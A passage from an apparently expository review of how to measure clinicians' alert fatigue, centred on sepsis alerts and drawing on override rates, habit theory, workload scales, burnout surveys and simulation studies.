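By contrast, the hospital's information systems administration, which managed the alerts, considered an alert successful if it fired as designed, according to Khan and Schnipper. One staff member called an acceptance rate of 20 percent "really good". A monthly review usually considered only alerts that clinicians accepted 1 percent of the time or less, and the hospital retired at most two of its thousands of alerts a month. A sepsis alert that clinicians accepted 5 percent of the time would probably not have been reviewed, however much they disliked it.

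These interviews cannot show how common any opinion is. An email to about 444 clinicians produced four volunteers, and colleagues suggested the other 11 interviewees as people who might be interested. People with strong views were probably more likely to take part. The interviewer was an attending physician, and most of the interviewees were trainees, who might have been reluctant to admit to closing alerts unread.

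Interviews can also add to the reasons clinicians record in the log. At one children's hospital, emergency physicians most often rejected a sepsis alert because, in their clinical judgement, the child did not look in shock. But only seven of the 22 physicians interviewed there said they decided purely on the patient's characteristics. The other 15 also considered factors such as conditions in the department, their own way of practising and the design of the alert.

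### Overriding as a habit

An override rate measures an alert's usefulness only if clinicians read the alert before declining it. In *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017), Baysari and colleagues question whether they do. They propose that when clinicians receive too many alerts, overriding gradually becomes a habit, triggered by cues in the surroundings and carried out with little conscious intention.

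Some of the doctors in the study by Newton and colleagues described something very similar. They could often predict an alert from what they had just done in the system, and they recognised it by its title, colour or layout. One described the process as "so mindless". In a survey reported in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55 percent of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them and 76 percent found alerts helpful, so at least 31 percent found alerts helpful but still dismissed some unread. The 55 percent figure does not show how often physicians dismissed alerts unread.

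Habit differs from overload because it does not require the clinician to be tired or busy. The two lead to different expectations:

| Change | Habit | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician is rested and the ward is quiet | Quick overrides continue | Overrides fall |
| The hospital removes many other alerts | Little change at first | Overrides fall |
| The same warning appears in an unfamiliar window | The clinician stops to read it | Little improvement, since reading takes more effort |
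| A new warning appears in the familiar window | The clinician overrides it as usual | The response depends on how busy the clinician is |

Habit is harder to separate from desensitisation, because showing the alert in an unfamiliar window would probably disrupt both. A desensitised clinician reacts less to the alert, while a clinician with a habit has learned a particular action and performs it when the alert appears.

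Researchers could measure habit by asking clinicians how strongly they agree that they override alerts "automatically" or "without thinking", as psychologists do for other habits. But people are bad at reporting what they do without thinking, so a test of behaviour would be more convincing. A simulation could show clinicians the same harmless warning many times, then an important one in an identical window. If they override the important warning just as quickly, they are responding to the window's appearance.

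A test that changes the alert window's appearance should run for more than a few days. One doctor told Newton and colleagues that colour stopped helping after an alert had appeared 20 times in a day. Others said that a new role or a mistake had made them read alerts again, but that they would probably fall back into the old pattern.

A nurse who sees a sepsis alert once or twice a month is unlikely to develop a habit of closing it from that alert alone. But if it appears in the same kind of window as dozens of routine reminders, the nurse may close it out of a habit learned from those reminders. Giving the sepsis alert a distinctive window might then help more than raising its threshold.

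### Workload scales and fatigue questionnaires

Kane-Gill, O'Connor and colleagues (2017), in *Technologic Distractions (Part 1)*, reviewed 26 articles on ways to reduce alert fatigue, mainly in intensive care. They concluded that the field needs standard metrics for fatigue, and they suggested some. Measuring inappropriate overrides and cognitive load separately is useful because each helps to interpret the other:

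| | High cognitive load | Low cognitive load |
|---|---|---|
| Many inappropriate overrides | Overload is a likely cause | Habit, distrust or lack of knowledge is more likely |
| Few inappropriate overrides | Clinicians are coping, but with effort | No sign of a problem |

The bottom left cell describes clinicians who still respond well to alerts but find doing so exhausting. Neither an override rate nor a chart review would identify them.

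The best-known scale for mental workload is the NASA Task Load Index, which researchers developed for aviation and now use in many fields. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how poorly they performed, effort and frustration. They then compare the six in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times someone chooses an item becomes its weight. If *r* is each rating and *w* its weight, the score is

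workload = Σ*wr*/15

Suppose a nurse gives ratings of 70, 10, 80, 30, 60 and 70, in the order above, with weights of 4, 0, 5, 1, 2 and 3. The weighted score is 1,040/15, or 69. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings, which would give 53. Scores from the two methods are therefore not interchangeable.

The scale measures the load of a whole task, whatever caused it. A score taken at the end of a shift in a crowded emergency department would be almost useless for judging a sepsis alert that appeared once. The scale works better in an experiment where clinicians do the same work with and without alerts, because the difference between the scores is then due to the alerts.

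Some questionnaires ask about alerts directly. *Electronic Health Record Alert-Related Workload as a Predictor of Burnout* (Gregory, Russo and Singh, 2017) used five statements about alert burden, which clinicians rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that the clinician received too many alerts to easily pick out the important ones, and another was that they received more than they could handle well.

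The five items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.74, which Gregory and colleagues considered reliable. Alpha measures how consistently people answer related items. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, it is roughly

α = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With five items, an alpha of 0.74 corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.36. This suggests that the items measure something in common, but not that it is alert fatigue. To validate the scale, researchers would also need to show that people with high scores respond worse to alerts that matter.

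The two sample statements are about overload. A clinician who closes every alert out of habit might disagree with both, because the alerts no longer take any effort. In Newton and colleagues' study, many of the doctors who cleared alerts at a glance did not feel fatigued, so they could score low on this scale.

Questionnaires about alarm fatigue also exist, mostly for intensive care staff who hear bedside monitors all day. To use one for sepsis alerts, researchers would need to replace the questions about noise and validate the new version. Winters, Cvach and colleagues (2018), in *Technological Distractions (Part 2)*, found no study in their review that had measured alarm fatigue directly, and no agreed valid measure of it. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a later review, sought a common definition but found that many publications gave only loose descriptions or none. Those descriptions included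 sensory overload, emotional strain, desensitisation and slower responses, so two questionnaires could each be reliable and still measure different things.

### Perceived and actual burden

If the number of alerts wears clinicians down, those who receive more should feel more burdened. In a survey of 16 primary care clinicians at a US Veterans Affairs hospital, Gregory and colleagues compared perceived burden with the hours that clinicians reported spending on alerts each day, and tested whether either was related to burnout. The alerts were inbox notifications, such as test results and refill requests, which clinicians work through when they have time.

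The table shows how many standard deviations each part of burnout rose for a rise of one standard deviation in each measure, after adjustment for the other measure and for time in the job:

| Part of burnout | Perceived burden | Hours spent on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fatigue | 0.58 (*P* = 0.02) | 0.29 (*P* = 0.21) |
| Cognitive weariness | 0.53 (*P* = 0.04) | 0.00 (*P* = 0.99) |
| Emotional exhaustion | 0.36 (*P* = 0.23) | −0.04 (*P* = 0.87) |

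Gregory and colleagues conclude that the perception of burden matters more than the time alerts take, but the evidence for this is weak. Perceived burden and hours spent on alerts had a nonsignificant correlation of 0.24. With only 16 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with a strong link between the two.

The hours were also the clinicians' own estimates, although the study calls them objective. *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout* compared answers from staff at a Canadian academic mental health hospital with usage logs and found that staff tended to overestimate their time in the record system. Errors like these make a real link between hours and burnout harder to detect. Perceived burden and burnout came from the same questionnaire on the same day, and someone who is exhausted may rate everything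 as more of a burden, so burnout could be causing the perceived burden.

A much larger study, *Changes in Electronic Notification Volume and Primary Care Provider Burnout* (2023), used notification counts. It covered 138 Veterans Health Administration facilities before and after a national effort to cut low-value notifications, with survey answers from 6,459 clinicians. The average fell from 128 to 114 notifications a day, but the change varied widely between facilities. Burnout was defined as reporting symptoms at least once a week.

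Changes in notification volume had no significant association with changes in burnout. At facilities where volume hardly changed, burnout fell from 51.1 to 43.8 percent between 2016 and 2018. It fell further, from 61.3 to 46.3 percent, at facilities where notifications rose by more than 30 percent. Only seven facilities were in that group, and they had started with the highest burnout, so some of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually bad year.

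This is better evidence that the number of notifications is a poor guide to burnout, at least over the range these facilities covered. The study suggests this may be partly because clinicians already ignored some of the notifications that disappeared. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* gives a similar example for medication alerts. Of the physicians surveyed, 81 percent felt overwhelmed by the volume, but removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what they prescribed. The removed alerts probably had little influence on prescribing, but this does not show whether the physicians felt less overwhelmed without them.

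Burnout is an indirect measure of alert fatigue, since staffing, pay and difficult patients affect it too. A more direct study would give clinicians a scale of alert burden and compare their scores with how well they distinguish true alerts from false ones. If the clinicians who felt most burdened responded as well as the others, the hospital would have a problem with staff wellbeing but not yet with missed sepsis cases.

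### Watching clinicians respond

An observer can see a nurse examine a patient before clicking "no infection suspected", which a log cannot show. But sepsis alerts are rare, and someone following a single San Diego nurse would wait about 90 working hours for one. Stationing the observer in an emergency department would be more practical, because the two San Diego departments averaged about four alerts a day each. The observer could then ask the nurse about the decision straight away. Staff may take more care when they know someone is watching, so observation probably underestimates careless overrides.

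Simulation lets researchers trigger alerts instead of waiting for them. It also avoids the problem of the reference standard, because the researchers decide which patients in the cases have sepsis. In a simulation by van der Sijs and colleagues, doctors entered prepared prescriptions that set off medication alerts, then explained their responses to the researchers. The explanations matter because a doctor can make the right choice for a bad reason. Someone who overrides a false alert because "these are always wrong" would also override a true one.

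The share of simulated alerts that are true affects the result. If half are true, researchers can estimate d′ from fairly few cases, but participants will soon learn to take the alerts more seriously than they would on a ward. If 12 percent are true, the test is more realistic, but each participant would need about 100 alerts to see 12 true ones. Researchers could shorten the test by having more participants answer fewer cases each, but the results for individuals would be less reliable.

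Simulations can also test how clinicians respond when a predictive model finds nothing wrong. In the simulation in *Decision effect of a deep-learning model*, emergency physicians decided whether children with head injuries needed a CT scan, with advice from a model that predicted whether there was bleeding inside the skull. The physicians were more likely to accept the model's advice when it predicted bleeding. When it predicted no bleeding, their response depended on the physicians' age and years of experience.

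Accepting more of the positive predictions could be good judgement, because missing a bleed is usually worse than doing an unnecessary scan. Hospitals normally show sepsis alerts only for positive predictions, so their logs contain no responses to negative ones. A simulation could test whether clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance and overlook patients the model has missed.

Eye tracking can help establish whether participants read an alert. A camera follows their gaze, and researchers measure how long it rests on each part of the screen. If a doctor closes a sepsis alert without looking at the patient's risk factors, the doctor cannot have based that decision on them, unless he or she had already seen them elsewhere. A doctor may also look at the text without taking it in. To check for this, researchers could hide the screen right after some responses and ask what the alert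 said, but only near the end of the session, because participants would read more carefully once they expected the question.
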